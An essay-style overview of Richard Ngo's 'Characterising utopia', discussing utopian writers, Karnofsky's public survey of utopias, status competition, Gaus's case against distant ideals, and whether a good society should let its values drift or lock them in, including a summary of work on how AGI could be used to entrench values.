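# Richard Ngo's "Characterising utopia" and the question of value lock-in

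## Earlier pictures of a good future and what Ngo found missing

*Characterising utopia* is an essay by Richard Ngo about how the future could be much better than the present. Ngo is an artificial intelligence researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. He published the essay in January 2020 on his blog, Thinking Complete, and also posted it on the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum. A utopia here means a possible future much better than the present, which need not be perfect or finished. Most of the essay lists individual features that such a future might have. It ends with a group of changes where Ngo says he does not know which direction is desirable.

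The last entry in that group concerns value drift, the change in a society's values over time, whether or not it is an improvement. A society that permanently stopped the drift would have reached value lock-in, a state in which nobody can change the values that determine the long-term future anymore. Ngo gives the question four sentences and takes no side. He focuses mainly on a different problem, which is that earlier writers on the good future had each, in his view, looked at only part of it.

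### Transhumanists, utopian novelists and utilitarians

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human lifespan, abilities and experience far beyond present limits. Ngo quotes a passage from the Transhumanist FAQ, written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, about what many transhumanists want to become. They want minds that surpass a human genius by as much as humans surpass other primates, bodies that don't age or fall ill, control over their moods and desires, and states of consciousness that present brains cannot reach. Bostrom expressed similar hopes in his fictional "Letter from Utopia" (2008). A posthuman in the far future writes to the people of the distant past, tells them how wonderful life has become, and urges them to conquer ageing and death, raise human intelligence and end suffering.

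Ngo objects that Bostrom's picture leaves out other people. Nearly everything Bostrom names is a trait that one person could have alone, and even love appears as an individual capacity, next to artistic appreciation. Ngo observes that most people put their relationships first when asked what makes their lives meaningful. He makes the same criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, quoting his line "It doesn't get any better than fun". He also finds Iain M. Banks' Culture novels very individualistic, though he ranks them as the foremost utopia in modern science fiction. They depict a rich spacefaring civilisation whose citizens live more or less as they please. The criticism fits Yudkowsky less well than Bostrom, since one of Yudkowsky's essays on what he calls fun theory, "Interpersonal Entanglement", is about why people's lives should stay bound up with each other.

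Utopian novelists had many ideas about relationships. In *Walden Two* (1948) the psychologist B. F. Skinner imagined a community whose members work about four hours a day and earn points toward more leisure by doing unpleasant jobs. They raise children communally. Thanking someone personally is taboo, because a code of self-control teaches members to credit every achievement to the community. Ngo quotes a passage in which one of Skinner's characters asks why nobody runs experiments to find out how individuals should behave for the good of the group. Another passage describes training people to bear annoyance by exposing them to it in small steps, as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Aldous Huxley's *Island* (1962) has Mutual Adoption Clubs, each with fifteen to twenty-five couples of all ages, in which everybody adopts everybody else. The islanders also give their most domineering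 men strenuous and dangerous work, so that these men use up their love of power on things instead of people.

Skinner and Huxley treat social life as something that people can redesign, which is what Ngo misses in the transhumanists. His objection to this kind of writing is that it usually leaves out how far technology could change the human condition. Skinner's people have better habits than their neighbours, but they have the same bodies and can expect to die at much the same age. (Huxley's islanders do take a mind-altering drug, so the objection is not quite fair to him.)

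Ngo wants the two kinds of improvement together because, he argues, material quality of life has risen for a long time while social quality of life has not clearly risen with it, and the first may even get in the way of the second. People who spend less time getting necessities can be more individualistic. They also have more time for status games, in which people can gain rank only if others lose it. If he is right, the transhumanist programme could achieve its goals and still leave people lonely and envious. Ngo says he does not know how to solve this.

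The remaining tradition is utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the most welfare. In the simplest version, a utilitarian scores how well each person's life goes, adds up the scores, and prefers the future with the largest total. If the scores measure pleasure, that future would be the sort of world Holden Karnofsky described in *Visualizing Utopia*, though he presented it as the radical extreme of a range of utopias, not as a portrait of utilitarianism. Everyone in it is as happy as possible all the time. Their happiness might be a stupor, calm acceptance, or one nice moment repeated forever with no memory of earlier repetitions to make it boring. Karnofsky noted that so many people find this unappealing that it rarely comes up in conversations about utopia.

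Friendship and knowledge count in such a sum only as sources of pleasure. Ngo reports the usual criticism, that single measures of welfare oversimplify the range of goods people care about, but he doesn't argue the point himself and refers readers to an encyclopedia for the debate. Utilitarians have answers to this criticism. Some define welfare as getting what one wants. Others define it as having certain goods, such as friendship and understanding, whether or not they bring pleasure, and they would need something like Ngo's list before they could add up welfare.

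### Karnofsky's survey

Ngo hesitated for some time before publishing the essay because it felt naive to him. His claims did not form a single story, but he eventually decided this was a merit, because grand narratives are seductive and more likely to miss the point. He also cited Karnofsky's finding that describing a utopia puts people off, because any description gives the impression that a central authority has planned the whole society. Ngo took this as another reason to discuss a utopia's features separately.

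Karnofsky founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and by 2018 he was running Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave away more than $100 million a year (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*). He had looked for serious work on what a much better society might be like and found very little. The one academic field on the subject, utopian studies, grew out of literary criticism. At its annual conference he heard people use "utopian" as an insult, and several attendees told him they had come because the venue was nearby. So he collected descriptions of utopias from existing writings, added some of his own, and asked members of the public to rate them.

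Ngo was already citing Karnofsky's work in January 2020, so the survey is older than the essay. The account that gives the scores comes from posts Karnofsky wrote in 2021 for his blog, Cold Takes, where he dated the survey to "a few years ago". The last of these posts, *Utopia links*, was published on 23 December 2021. Ngo's essay quotes the remark about centralisation but none of the numbers.

*Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* reports that Karnofsky recruited several hundred people through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies, and had them score each description on a 5-point scale. No utopia averaged as high as 4. The highest-scoring description was about freedom. In that world, people may do whatever they like as long as they leave others alone, including buying and selling anything and choosing how their children are educated. Technology and wealth have advanced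 so far that everyone can afford whatever they want, and everyone is happy, with strong friendships and enjoyable days. Karnofsky's description centred on government "performed horribly". This order surprised him because the respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left.

Single properties scored much higher. Karnofsky reports three with scores of 4.5 or higher: "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender".

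The winning text includes wealth, friendship and happiness for everybody as well as freedom, so its score can't be credited to freedom alone. Karnofsky also tested a version without the happiness, wealth and fulfilment, and it still came third, so freedom evidently has some appeal of its own. But the other descriptions in the top five all emphasized the absence of scarcity. Even the shorter freedom text implies some wealth, because people who can do whatever they want are presumably not short of money.

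Karnofsky attributes the low scores to the way a detailed utopia tends to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. It sounds dull because much of what people enjoy, including a good deal of humour and friendship, involves conflict or shared difficulty. It sounds homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of life in any detail, and each suits only a small part of the population. It sounds alien because people notice the absence of things they value in their present lives but could not easily name. Karnofsky tested this on himself with a summary of *Walden Two*. The individual sentences about short hours and free choice of work sounded like improvements, but together they made him imagine fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. By the end, the place seemed nearly identical to Huxley's *Brave New World*, which Huxley meant as a warning.

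The freedom text avoids some of this by being vague. It resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for a meta-utopia, a framework in which people choose among many societies and can move between them. Nozick listed many people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. Readers of such a proposal can assume that whatever they like about their own lives will survive. But as Karnofsky points out, nobody can picture it very well, so it does not move people much.

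All this favours Ngo's method. Someone rating "no one goes hungry" can imagine the rest of the world unchanged or improved to their taste. Someone rating a whole society has to accept the communal nurseries along with the short working day, and may give it a low score because of a single repellent detail. A description of a whole society also has to specify who arranges things, which a list can leave open, and this creates the impression of central control.

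People can agree on the value of every property of a good society and still disagree widely about how to combine them. Suppose three groups of equal size all give 5 out of 5 to peace, to personal freedom and to material equality. These goods sometimes conflict, so a full description of a society has to settle which one gives way. Each group wants a different good to come first, and gives 5 to a society that shares its priority and 3 to any other. Every society that puts one of the three first then averages (5 + 3 + 3) / 3, or about 3.7, even though everyone agrees on the value of each good. Karnofsky found roughly this pattern, but we can't tell from his results whether it arose this way or because whole utopias are hard to describe well. He doubts that any one world would suit everyone, and notes in *Visualizing Utopia* that some people think it important to get rid of economic inequality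 while others think it important to keep it.

Judging features one by one raises a related worry. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that very similar societies may differ greatly in how good they are, because the effect of one institution depends on the others around it. Gaus directed this argument at people who take a distant ideal as their guide, but it also applies to lists of features. If a feature is good in some surroundings and harmful in others, a high score for the feature by itself is weak evidence that a society containing it is good.

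The three properties Karnofsky singles out are also a narrow sample of what Ngo has in mind. Each is the absence of something almost everyone already considers bad. Ngo's list has entries like these, such as the end of war, but it also includes people uploading their minds into virtual worlds and merging with one another through brain interfaces. The scores don't support the last two, which would probably score much lower.

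Ngo hoped that a clearer vision of utopia would motivate people to work on the obstacles to it, and there is some experimental evidence for this. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies of how thinking about an ideal society affects people. More utopian-minded participants were more inclined to want change and to criticise existing society, but also more prone to compensation, which roughly means taking comfort in the ideal as an escape. Prompting participants to think about utopia strengthened their intentions to criticise society and to change it. The last study indicated that the effect works through contrast, with people first imagining the better society and then comparing the present one with it. These findings concern intentions, which are easy to form. They also concern people who have a utopian vision in mind, whereas readers of a list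 of separate features have to assemble one themselves. Ngo's format makes agreement easier but may therefore motivate readers less, although they can still compare each entry with the present.

Finally, the respondents could judge only by the values they already held. Karnofsky thinks an accurate description of today's world could easily have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, even though he believes it is probably much better overall than theirs. A low score for an unfamiliar society may therefore reflect how different it is from the present more than how bad it is. High scores are open to the same doubt, because if values drift far enough, people might no longer care about some of the things that almost everyone now approves of.

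## What the 2020 essay says would make the future better

*Characterising utopia* contains several dozen entries in three groups, covering individual lives, relationships with others and humanity overall. Most are a few sentences long, and narrower entries are nested under broader ones. Ngo doesn't arrange them into a single story because he distrusts grand narratives. A change qualifies for these groups if there is a straightforward reason to think it would be better than both the status quo and a change in the opposite direction. Changes that fail this test go in an undecided group at the end.

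The test determines only the direction of a change, not how far to go or what to give up when two entries conflict. Ngo explains in a footnote that he wrote much of the essay in the future tense for style, and asks readers to take his descriptions as expressions of possibility and hope, not confident predictions. Evidence that a technology is a long way off therefore doesn't count against an entry, but a reason to think the change is undesirable would.

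### Individual lives

Ngo starts with health, perhaps the most obvious way to improve the human condition. He wants cures for diseases, fewer accidents, and more attention to mental illness, which he considers particularly neglected. He counts ageing as a disease, and on some moral views the most important one, because it prevents people from living fulfilling lives many times longer than they now expect. He admits that a society without death would be complicated, but doesn't think this justifies tolerating "the moral outrage of involuntary mortality".

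Ngo expects automation to end the need to work for a living. If the growth of the last few centuries continues for centuries more, almost everyone will be very rich by present standards. People might eventually upload their minds and live in shared virtual worlds, where they could have any possession on demand. The later entries apply equally to physical and virtual surroundings, so a reader who dislikes uploading can still accept them.

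Ngo argues that evolution left people badly off, because the worst pain is much more extreme than the greatest pleasure and easier to experience. He hopes bioengineering and neuroscience will make it possible to move towards eradicating suffering, the goal of the philosopher David Pearce's abolitionist project. Something like mild pain or frustration could remain, to give life variety. He thinks the most horrific suffering today is that of trillions of animals, and he would extend the same concern to aliens and AIs if they are conscious.

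A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the balance of pleasure and displeasure differs between senses. Despite having eaten raw bugs, the commenter had never tasted anything even a quarter as bad as beef Wellington is good. Smell and touch also seemed slightly favourable, while temperature seemed mostly unpleasant. Someone joked in reply that losing the sense of temperature could make people 5% happier, and the response was that people without it would burn themselves.

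None of this refutes Ngo, who was comparing extremes. Taste may offer more pleasure than displeasure, and the worst bodily pain may still be far more intense than the pleasure of the best meal. The remark about burns is a bigger problem for him, because pain warns people of injury and Ngo mentions only its value as variety. Pearce answers that a drop from great pleasure to lesser pleasure could serve as the warning.

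Ngo has in mind much more than a life without pain. He sees no fundamental reason why the ecstasy of someone's best day couldn't be their ordinary mood. He also expects future people to design emotions that nobody has now. The ability to enjoy music, he says, is an evolutionary accident that greatly enriches people's lives, so emotions designed on purpose might enrich them much more.

Ngo also says that humans are more than "happiness machines". They want to achieve things, and they get less from goals they can reach without effort. A good future should therefore offer goals that are hard but possible. Such goals become more difficult to provide as life improves, because fewer people would need help with serious problems. Ngo concedes this but suggests that people could still make a difference to their friends and families. Some would want to learn or make art, and those who don't enjoy striving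 could look for contentment instead. With long enough lives, people could spend centuries on one project.

Virtue has more to do with how people respond to events than with what happens to them. Ngo doesn't define it. He notes that Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha emphasised different virtues, and leaves the choice to individuals and societies.

Ngo argues for greater intelligence by analogy with the step from a chimpanzee-sized brain to a human one, which gave access to whole new areas of thought. Further steps might do the same. More intelligent people could also understand their own motives better. They might become unified agents, able to make a good choice and stick to it despite anger or addiction. Ngo suggests that brain modification, or an AI assistant that nudges people to be more consistent, might achieve this.

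The undecided list also includes modifying one's own mind, because competition might press people to cut out the parts that make them human. Ngo originally credited this worry to *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a future populated by computer emulations of human brains. A commenter on LessWrong, almost certainly Hanson himself given the use of the first person, wrote "I'm not one of them" about people who claim this might happen in an Age of Em, and called it unlikely in the short run. Ngo apologised and cited the blogger Scott Alexander instead.

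A very long life also needs some sense of progress. Ngo had discussed this in *Implementations of immortality* (2018), a blog post about what would keep people happy through lives of any length. A friend had proposed continual novelty. Ngo answered that almost every game of Go is new, but people would eventually tire of Go, and later of all board games. He thought the most valuable kind of novelty was a change of perspective that lets people find meaning in things they didn't appreciate before.

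The 2020 essay therefore suggests that lives could consist of distinct phases, each with its own opportunities and challenges. People would choose to move on when they had gained all they wanted from a phase, whereas in the 2018 post strong norms about which activities suit which age would have pushed them along. The next phase might make no sense to them beforehand, just as children don't understand what it is like to be an adult.

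Ngo also wants guardrails that make it very hard to ruin an extended life irreversibly. People would have more to lose than they do now, and far more power to alter themselves. He doesn't describe how the guardrails would work, and it looks especially difficult to protect someone who might alter their own mind so that they no longer wanted to change it back. A guardrail could help only by blocking the change in advance or by overruling the altered person afterwards, and either would limit the self-determination that Ngo praises a few entries earlier.

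### Relationships

Ngo finds it plausible that Westerners are poorer in relationships than they have ever been, though he offers no data. He imagines a society that has been as successful with friendship as ours has been with science and engineering. Such a society would give people more time for each other, help them find people who suit them, and teach them how to be a good friend, a skill he values above almost anything people learn in classes.

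Ngo also wants people to belong to close groups, such as a circle of lifelong friends, a large family, or soldiers who trust each other with their lives. Soldiers are an awkward example, since he also looks forward to the end of war. He partly acknowledges this difficulty when he lists a lack of shared adversity as something that may keep people from trusting each other deeply. A utopia would presumably have even less adversity to share. Long projects and hard goals might replace some of it, but failing at a chosen project is rarely as serious as the dangers soldiers face.

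Further in the future, brain interfaces could link minds directly. Ngo expects this to feel like having another person finish one's thoughts. He reasons that each self already consists of many mental modules, so linking modules across brains could blur the boundaries between people. The linked people might become one larger person, temporarily or permanently. He counts better communication as a gain, but leaves open whether individuality should disappear.

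### The status problem

Ngo's greatest worry about relationships is that material progress may harm them, partly by giving people more free time for status games. He calls these games "negative-sum" because the players together lose more than they gain. If two neighbours each spend ten hours a week trying to have the more impressive house, one will come out ahead, as one would have anyway, and together they will have used up twenty hours.

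Greater wealth doesn't solve the problem of competition for status, because even a society that can give everyone a house can't give everyone the best house in the street. Ngo thinks that people want attractive partners, prestigious jobs and money in large part to look better than others, and that some simply enjoy dominating rivals.

A reader on the EA Forum recommended an economics paper on the same subject, *Beyond Accumulation and Technical Progress*, which proposes a different mechanism. Growth damages things that people used to enjoy for free, such as pleasant surroundings and company. People then work more to buy private substitutes, which produces more growth. If this is right, people may never get the free time that Ngo expects them to waste.

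Ngo proposes that people should have many different scales of success and tie their identities to the smaller communities they care about most. Jeff Kaufman's *Parallel Status Hierarchies* (2018) gives a simple model of how this might work. The members of each village agree on how they rank among themselves, and they all rank outsiders below the lowest villager. If a hundred people shared a single ranking, the lowest would have ninety-nine people above them. If they lived in ten villages of ten, the lowest member of each village would see only nine people above them and ninety below, so all hundred would believe they were in the top ten.

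Ngo links to the writer Katja Grace's objection that, in most simple models, dividing people into more groups doesn't increase the total amount of status. Ten groups have ten last places as well as ten first places, and within each group, every step up for one member is a step down for another. Kaufman avoids this result only because his villagers disagree about how the villages compare. Such disagreement can work for birdwatchers and folk dancers, who may never think about each other, but it works less well for people who know how the rest of the world sees them. Kaufman accepts that even a devoted birdwatcher will regard a senator or a film star as high-status. Kaufman also warns that studies linking status to health and happiness show only correlations.

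Ngo's other remedy is to ensure that nobody is at the bottom of every hierarchy all the time and that everyone can look forward to a period of respect. He refers to a system in one of his blog posts, apparently the age hierarchy in *Implementations of immortality*. In that system, older people receive respect simply for their age, and some prestigious groups admit only people above a certain age, so everyone's status keeps rising for as long as they live.

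At any given moment, an age hierarchy has as many low positions as any other ranking. Its advantage is that people move up as they get older. Ngo notes that their relative status would keep rising as long as people continued having children. If births stopped, the youngest generation would stay at the bottom forever. He also admits that age hierarchies have tended to hold back social and technological progress, which is a serious drawback for someone who hopes for both.

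These remedies would make losing less painful, and small communities might also reduce loneliness. But they would do little to reduce the time people spend competing, which could even increase if everyone had several rankings to climb. Ngo would like to redirect aggressive instincts into recreational sports, which would at least keep them out of careers and relationships. In a separate entry on positive norms, he makes a more promising proposal, that societies reward behaviour that contributes to general well-being. Scientists who compete for reputation produce discoveries whoever wins. Such rewards wouldn't make everyone feel successful, but less of their effort would be wasted.

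### Population, coordination and freedom

Ngo is more cautious about humanity as a whole, because people are bad at responding to large numbers in proportion to their size. But he hopes that people will come to understand the basic laws of nature and complex systems such as minds and societies. He also expects them to make moral progress. He can't predict where it will lead, but he thinks everyone should have the opportunity to live a good life, and probably certain basic rights, including the ability to take part in the main institutions of civil society. Humanity could try many ways of living, and might eventually split into species that experience different sides of life.

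He also wants a very large population, because he thinks the more people living worthwhile lives, the better. The resources of space could support trillions. But he wants to avoid a Malthusian future, in which population grows faster than wealth until most people have barely enough to survive.

How much these wishes conflict depends on how much resources matter to welfare. Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of a person's resources and is zero at subsistence. A society with enough to keep 1,000 people at subsistence could instead give ten people 100 times subsistence each, for a welfare of about 4.6 each and 46 in total. Total welfare is highest, at about 368, when there are about 368 people, each with 2.7 times subsistence and a welfare of 1. Anyone who cares only about the total should choose this larger and much poorer population. Ngo plainly doesn't care only about the total, but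 he never says how much individual comfort he would give up for more people.

Settling space would only postpone the problem. If settlers travel no faster than light, the volume of space they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population growing by a constant percentage must eventually outgrow it. The restraint needed might be mild. If nobody died and every couple had two children, each generation would add the same number of people. With three children per couple, each generation would be 50% larger than the last, reaching about eleven million times the original size after forty generations.

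Nearly everyone has to comply, because a group that keeps growing will eventually outnumber the groups that don't. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, expects the agents that most want resources to multiply until resources are scarce again. Even selfish people could make any number of copies of themselves. He considers restrictions by a central government the main way to prevent this. Ngo likewise says that avoiding a Malthusian future would require large-scale coordination, and he imagines a humanity "at one with itself" that can choose its own direction.

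That is in tension with his hope that people will shape their own lives. In *Implementations of immortality* Ngo argued that as long as people are free to choose, some will fall into addiction, lethargy or self-destruction. Stronger norms could make this rarer, but a society has to enforce its norms somehow. He suggested a shared mythos (a story so widely accepted that few people question it) and separate communities that rebels could join instead of causing havoc at home. He still thought it very hard to design norms that people would challenge only in harmless ways, because people can think about the system they live in and try to subvert it.

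The conflict is sharper for some entries than for others. Peace and population limits need nearly universal agreement because one group can ruin them for everybody else, but friendship, virtue and art don't. An ambitious community can live next to one that prefers to tend its gardens without either having to convert the other. Ngo's wish for shared norms would therefore threaten freedom much less if the compulsory ones covered only harms that spread from one group to others. The mythos is harder to defend, because people who never question the story they live by will find it difficult to achieve the self-understanding and moral progress that Ngo also wants.

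### Whether to aim at a distant ideal

One LessWrong reader, who called the essay "deeply underrated", asked whether anyone had written a story about a future that did well on Ngo's list. Such a story would have to settle many of these conflicts. A reader on the EA Forum doubted that a clearer vision of utopia would be of much practical use and mentioned Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, without fully accepting its argument. In that reader's summary, Gaus argues that people who aim at a distant utopia are likely to miss it and should make local improvements instead.

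Gaus (2018) illustrates the argument with a small model in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, a reply to commentators on the book. A society has to supply public goods, distribute private goods, set incomes and allocate jobs. It can leave each task to a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible societies. Ten tasks would give 59,049.

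Suppose a bureaucracy now supplies public goods and markets do everything else. A democratic socialist gives this society 50 points out of 100 for justice. The socialist's ideal, which scores 100, keeps the market for private goods and puts the other three tasks to a vote. Voting on public goods would bring society closer to the ideal, but it might lower the score to 40, because markets would still make some people rich enough to corrupt the vote. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes might raise the score to 60, but the socialist regards that as a step away from the ideal because it gives power to an elite of experts. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice". He argues that it becomes almost certain as the number of institutions and the connections between them increase.

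The dilemma would not arise if each institution contributed a fixed amount of justice regardless of the others, because people could then improve them one at a time and end up with the best society. People also can't say with much confidence how the distant societies would work, because nobody has lived in them. The philosopher John Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal*, expresses the advice as a metaphor in which people should probably climb the mountain they are on, since they probably can't see the highest one from there.

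A reply on the EA Forum drew the opposite conclusion, that we should search more widely if the best societies are likely to be far from the ones that local improvements lead to. Gaus agrees in part. He compares the problem to a manufacturer's. Most of its research teams should make small changes to the product, but it may also want a few to try something radical, because small changes can lead to a product that no further small change would improve but that is still far from the best. He also argues that people with different views of justice can help each other out of such dead ends by noticing possibilities the others have missed.

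The disagreement is largely about the harm that searching can do. A manufacturer can throw away a failed prototype, but people have to live in a failed society and may be unable to leave it. Wide search makes more sense when many communities try different things at once and people can move between them. Ngo's hope that humanity will explore many kinds of society fits this approach well, as long as the experiments are reversible.

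Gaus's objection is also weaker against Ngo than against the socialist, who has a blueprint. Most of Ngo's entries describe results, such as an end to loneliness, but not the institutions that would produce them. People can use these entries to judge a society once they know what it is like, without committing to a particular way of getting there. The objection is stronger against entries that recommend an arrangement, such as tying people's identities to small communities, because the same arrangement could do good in one society and harm in another.

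Gaus adds that people who came closer to their ideal would almost certainly re-evaluate it, because they would know more about how such a society works. They might decide that the ideal was still further away, or that they had already passed it. Ngo's list could change in the same way as people achieved parts of it, unless they had first made their present values permanent.

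## Whether a good society should fix its values

The last part of *Characterising utopia*, "Contentious changes", covers eight main changes, ending with value drift. Ngo thinks humanity might eventually want to make these changes, but they fail his test because he doesn't know which direction would be better.

### The undecided list

People have become more open over the past few centuries, but they also care more about a right to privacy. Ngo can imagine a good society with almost no secrets, and also one where everyone controls what others may know about them, including their name and appearance. He is also unsure about nature. Many people value contact with it, while transhumanists generally want to improve on it. Engineered ecosystems might be more peaceful and beautiful than present ones, but people who love nature now might not recognise them as natural.

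Today's gender, family and job roles don't suit everyone. Ngo suggests that people might replace them with equally strong roles that nobody has to accept. He hesitates to call this a gain, because the new roles could look bizarre to us even if our descendants found them normal. The hierarchical roles of past societies seem strange today, and our idea of romance may one day seem just as antiquated.

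Many older utopias depended on a shared way of life, while Banks' Culture lets individuals live as they please. Ngo leans towards freedom, partly because it seems more natural for a civilisation spread over astronomical distances, but he admits that the temperament of his time influences him. Freedom would make the rest of his list harder to achieve if people disagreed about their goals. But to stay unified, a society has to ostracise or condemn people who break its norms.

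Linked minds could merge until individuality was obsolete. Or people might value individuality more than they do now, because their lives would be much less transient. Technology for making many near-copies of oneself might also change how people feel about individuality. Ngo doesn't know whether to welcome the power to modify one's own mind or to choose one's children's characteristics. He is also unsure how far people should go with wireheading, which means stimulating pleasure directly instead of pursuing more complex goals. He had earlier hoped that ecstasy could become an ordinary mood, so his doubt is about giving up other pursuits for pleasure, not about pleasure itself.

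A society that changed its mind about privacy or romance would be an example of value drift. In "Characterising utopia", Ngo expects humanity's values to change significantly by default, and calls it a tricky question whether to prevent this. He says that preventing it implies a certain type of stagnation, and that we are glad the Ancient Greeks didn't lock in their values. But allowing it could lead to a world that looks "very weird and immoral by our modern sensibilities". He chooses neither course and proposes no safeguard against the dangers of either, though elsewhere in the essay he wants guardrails to protect individual lives.

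### What the Greek example supports

Nate Soares, who writes about AI risk, uses the Romans in the same way in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He asks readers to imagine the Romans locking in their morals 2,000 years ago, and adds that moral progress is real.

Our relief that this didn't happen is weak evidence that drift improves values. People today are glad that Greek values changed because they hold the values that came afterwards. If they had grown up in Sparta, they would probably prefer Spartan values. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a simple model of this in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025). He represents a culture's values as twenty-six parameters, each between −1 and +1, for attitudes to matters such as racial equality or sexual purity. If the parameters wander at random, there is no moral progress, yet people in every period will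 tend to find other values inferior to their own.

A simple calculation shows how convincing the illusion could be. Suppose each of the 26 parameters moves up or down by 0.1 at random every century, ignoring the limits at −1 and +1. The average squared distance between two periods grows by 26 × 0.01 = 0.26 per century. A society twenty-four centuries ago, roughly the time of Plato, would typically be √6.24, or about 2.5, away from present values, compared with about 1.8 for one twelve centuries ago and 0.5 for one a century ago. Anyone who measured goodness by closeness to present values would see a long, steady improvement, although nothing in the model improves. The same person would expect society twenty-four centuries from now to be about 2.5 away too, and so as bad as Plato's. A random walk would therefore explain both Ngo's gladness about the past and his unease about the future.

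Schwitzgebel suggests how historians could test whether history tends towards better values. If it does, cultures far from those values should slowly move closer, and cultures near them should stay or return. Under random drift, cultures would not tend to stay near any particular values, and trends would eventually reverse. He recommends comparing different cultures, because a single culture might keep moving in one direction for centuries through inertia.

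In Cofnas's summary, the philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that illiberal views dominated most of human history, but that cultures are already converging on moral equality, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence. Huemer argues that natural selection and culture can't explain this trend, and that it supports the existence of moral truths. Convergence is better evidence than our approval, but it could have another cause. Schwitzgebel passes on François Kammerer's suggestion that capitalism may simply have become dominant, which would give history a direction, but not a moral one.

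*Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, argues that people who already accept some moral standards can check whether societies have come to meet them, and gives the spread of human rights as an example. Such a check is enough to call the abolition of slavery an improvement. But someone deciding whether to let values keep drifting needs to know whether the process that produced abolition will go on producing improvements, and past successes don't settle that.

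The Greek example is stronger where the Greeks themselves had reasons to change. Aristotle reported that some people thought slavery unjust because it rested on force. Locking in Greek values would have ended that argument before it was settled. This is a reason to keep values open even if drift does not tend to improve them, because people can correct mistakes they would recognise by their own standards.

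Ngo counts moral progress as a clear good and describes it as a better understanding of ethics, whereas value drift is what happens by default. But progress is good almost by definition, since the word means change for the better. He gives no way for people living through a change to tell whether it is progress or drift.

Ngo also doesn't connect value drift with the rest of his list, so sorting his proposals by their effect on it requires inference. Exploring many kinds of society would probably keep values open to change, and so would splitting humanity into several species, because no single group could then decide for everyone. Strong coordination could help fix values, since a humanity able to choose its overall direction could also choose never to alter it. Permanent changes to human minds could remove the wish to reconsider. Very long lives might have a similar effect by slowing generational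 turnover. Some proposals could work either way. Coordination, for instance, could also protect diversity by stopping one society from conquering the others.

### How AI could stop the drift

Ngo treats preventing drift as something humanity could choose to do, but he doesn't explain how. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman address this in *AGI and Lock-in*, published on the EA Forum in October 2022 and on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, a year later. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people could use it to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that this is likely.

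They define a feature of the future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. Change need not be impossible, so the definition also covers rulers who have the power to change course but whose designers made them never want to.

An institution that wants to preserve its values first has to remember them. Writing records only a small part of what the writer thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. A stored mind could answer such questions. The institution could also correct errors in digital data by comparing copies. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would need to keep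 copies around the world.

It is harder to stop an AI's goals from changing as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an unchanged version of the original AI for each difficult case. Several copies could receive the evidence in different orders and compare their judgments, while less informed copies checked for signs that the better informed ones had departed from the original goals. All this requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could use slow and expensive solutions because it could keep rival AI systems out of use.

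An institution that was very afraid of value drift could also halt technological progress and forbid philosophical enquiry, so that awkward questions never arose. Its values could then survive even if they were incoherent. Ngo presents stagnation as a drawback of preventing drift, but here stagnation also helps to prevent it.

Finnveden and colleagues mention a middle course that Ngo's entry omits. An institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would avoid both complete stagnation and unguided drift. However, it might require some of the same methods as locking in one specific set of values, so a society that developed them for this purpose would also make that harmful kind of lock-in easier.

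### The long reflection

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill had considered what humanity should do about lock-in two months earlier, in his book *What We Owe the Future* (August 2022). He wants a "morally exploratory" world. His ideal is the long reflection, a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity debates what to aim for before committing itself. The philosopher Toby Ord had already proposed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020) as the second of three stages for humanity, after it has greatly reduced the risk of its own destruction and before it tries to achieve its full potential. MacAskill once imagined perhaps ten billion people working on the question for 10,000 years, which would be a very short time if humanity survived for billions of years.

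MacAskill's proposal addresses both sides of Ngo's dilemma. Values would continue to change, so people wouldn't be stuck with present mistakes, but reason, reflection and empathy would guide the change. MacAskill contrasts these with high birth rates and economic growth, which can help a culture spread without making it any better. He favours free speech, political experiments and fairly free migration, since where people choose to live is some evidence about which societies are good for them. He also considers limiting the population of any single country, to prevent one culture from conquering the rest. MacAskill accepts that this is paradoxical, because people would have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in.

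The philosopher Eric Schliesser objects, in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. Taking moral disagreement seriously would mean tolerating people who are closed-minded and averse to moral risk, many of whom will find MacAskill's aims repugnant. An exploratory society is therefore not neutral between values, because it favours people who like exploring.

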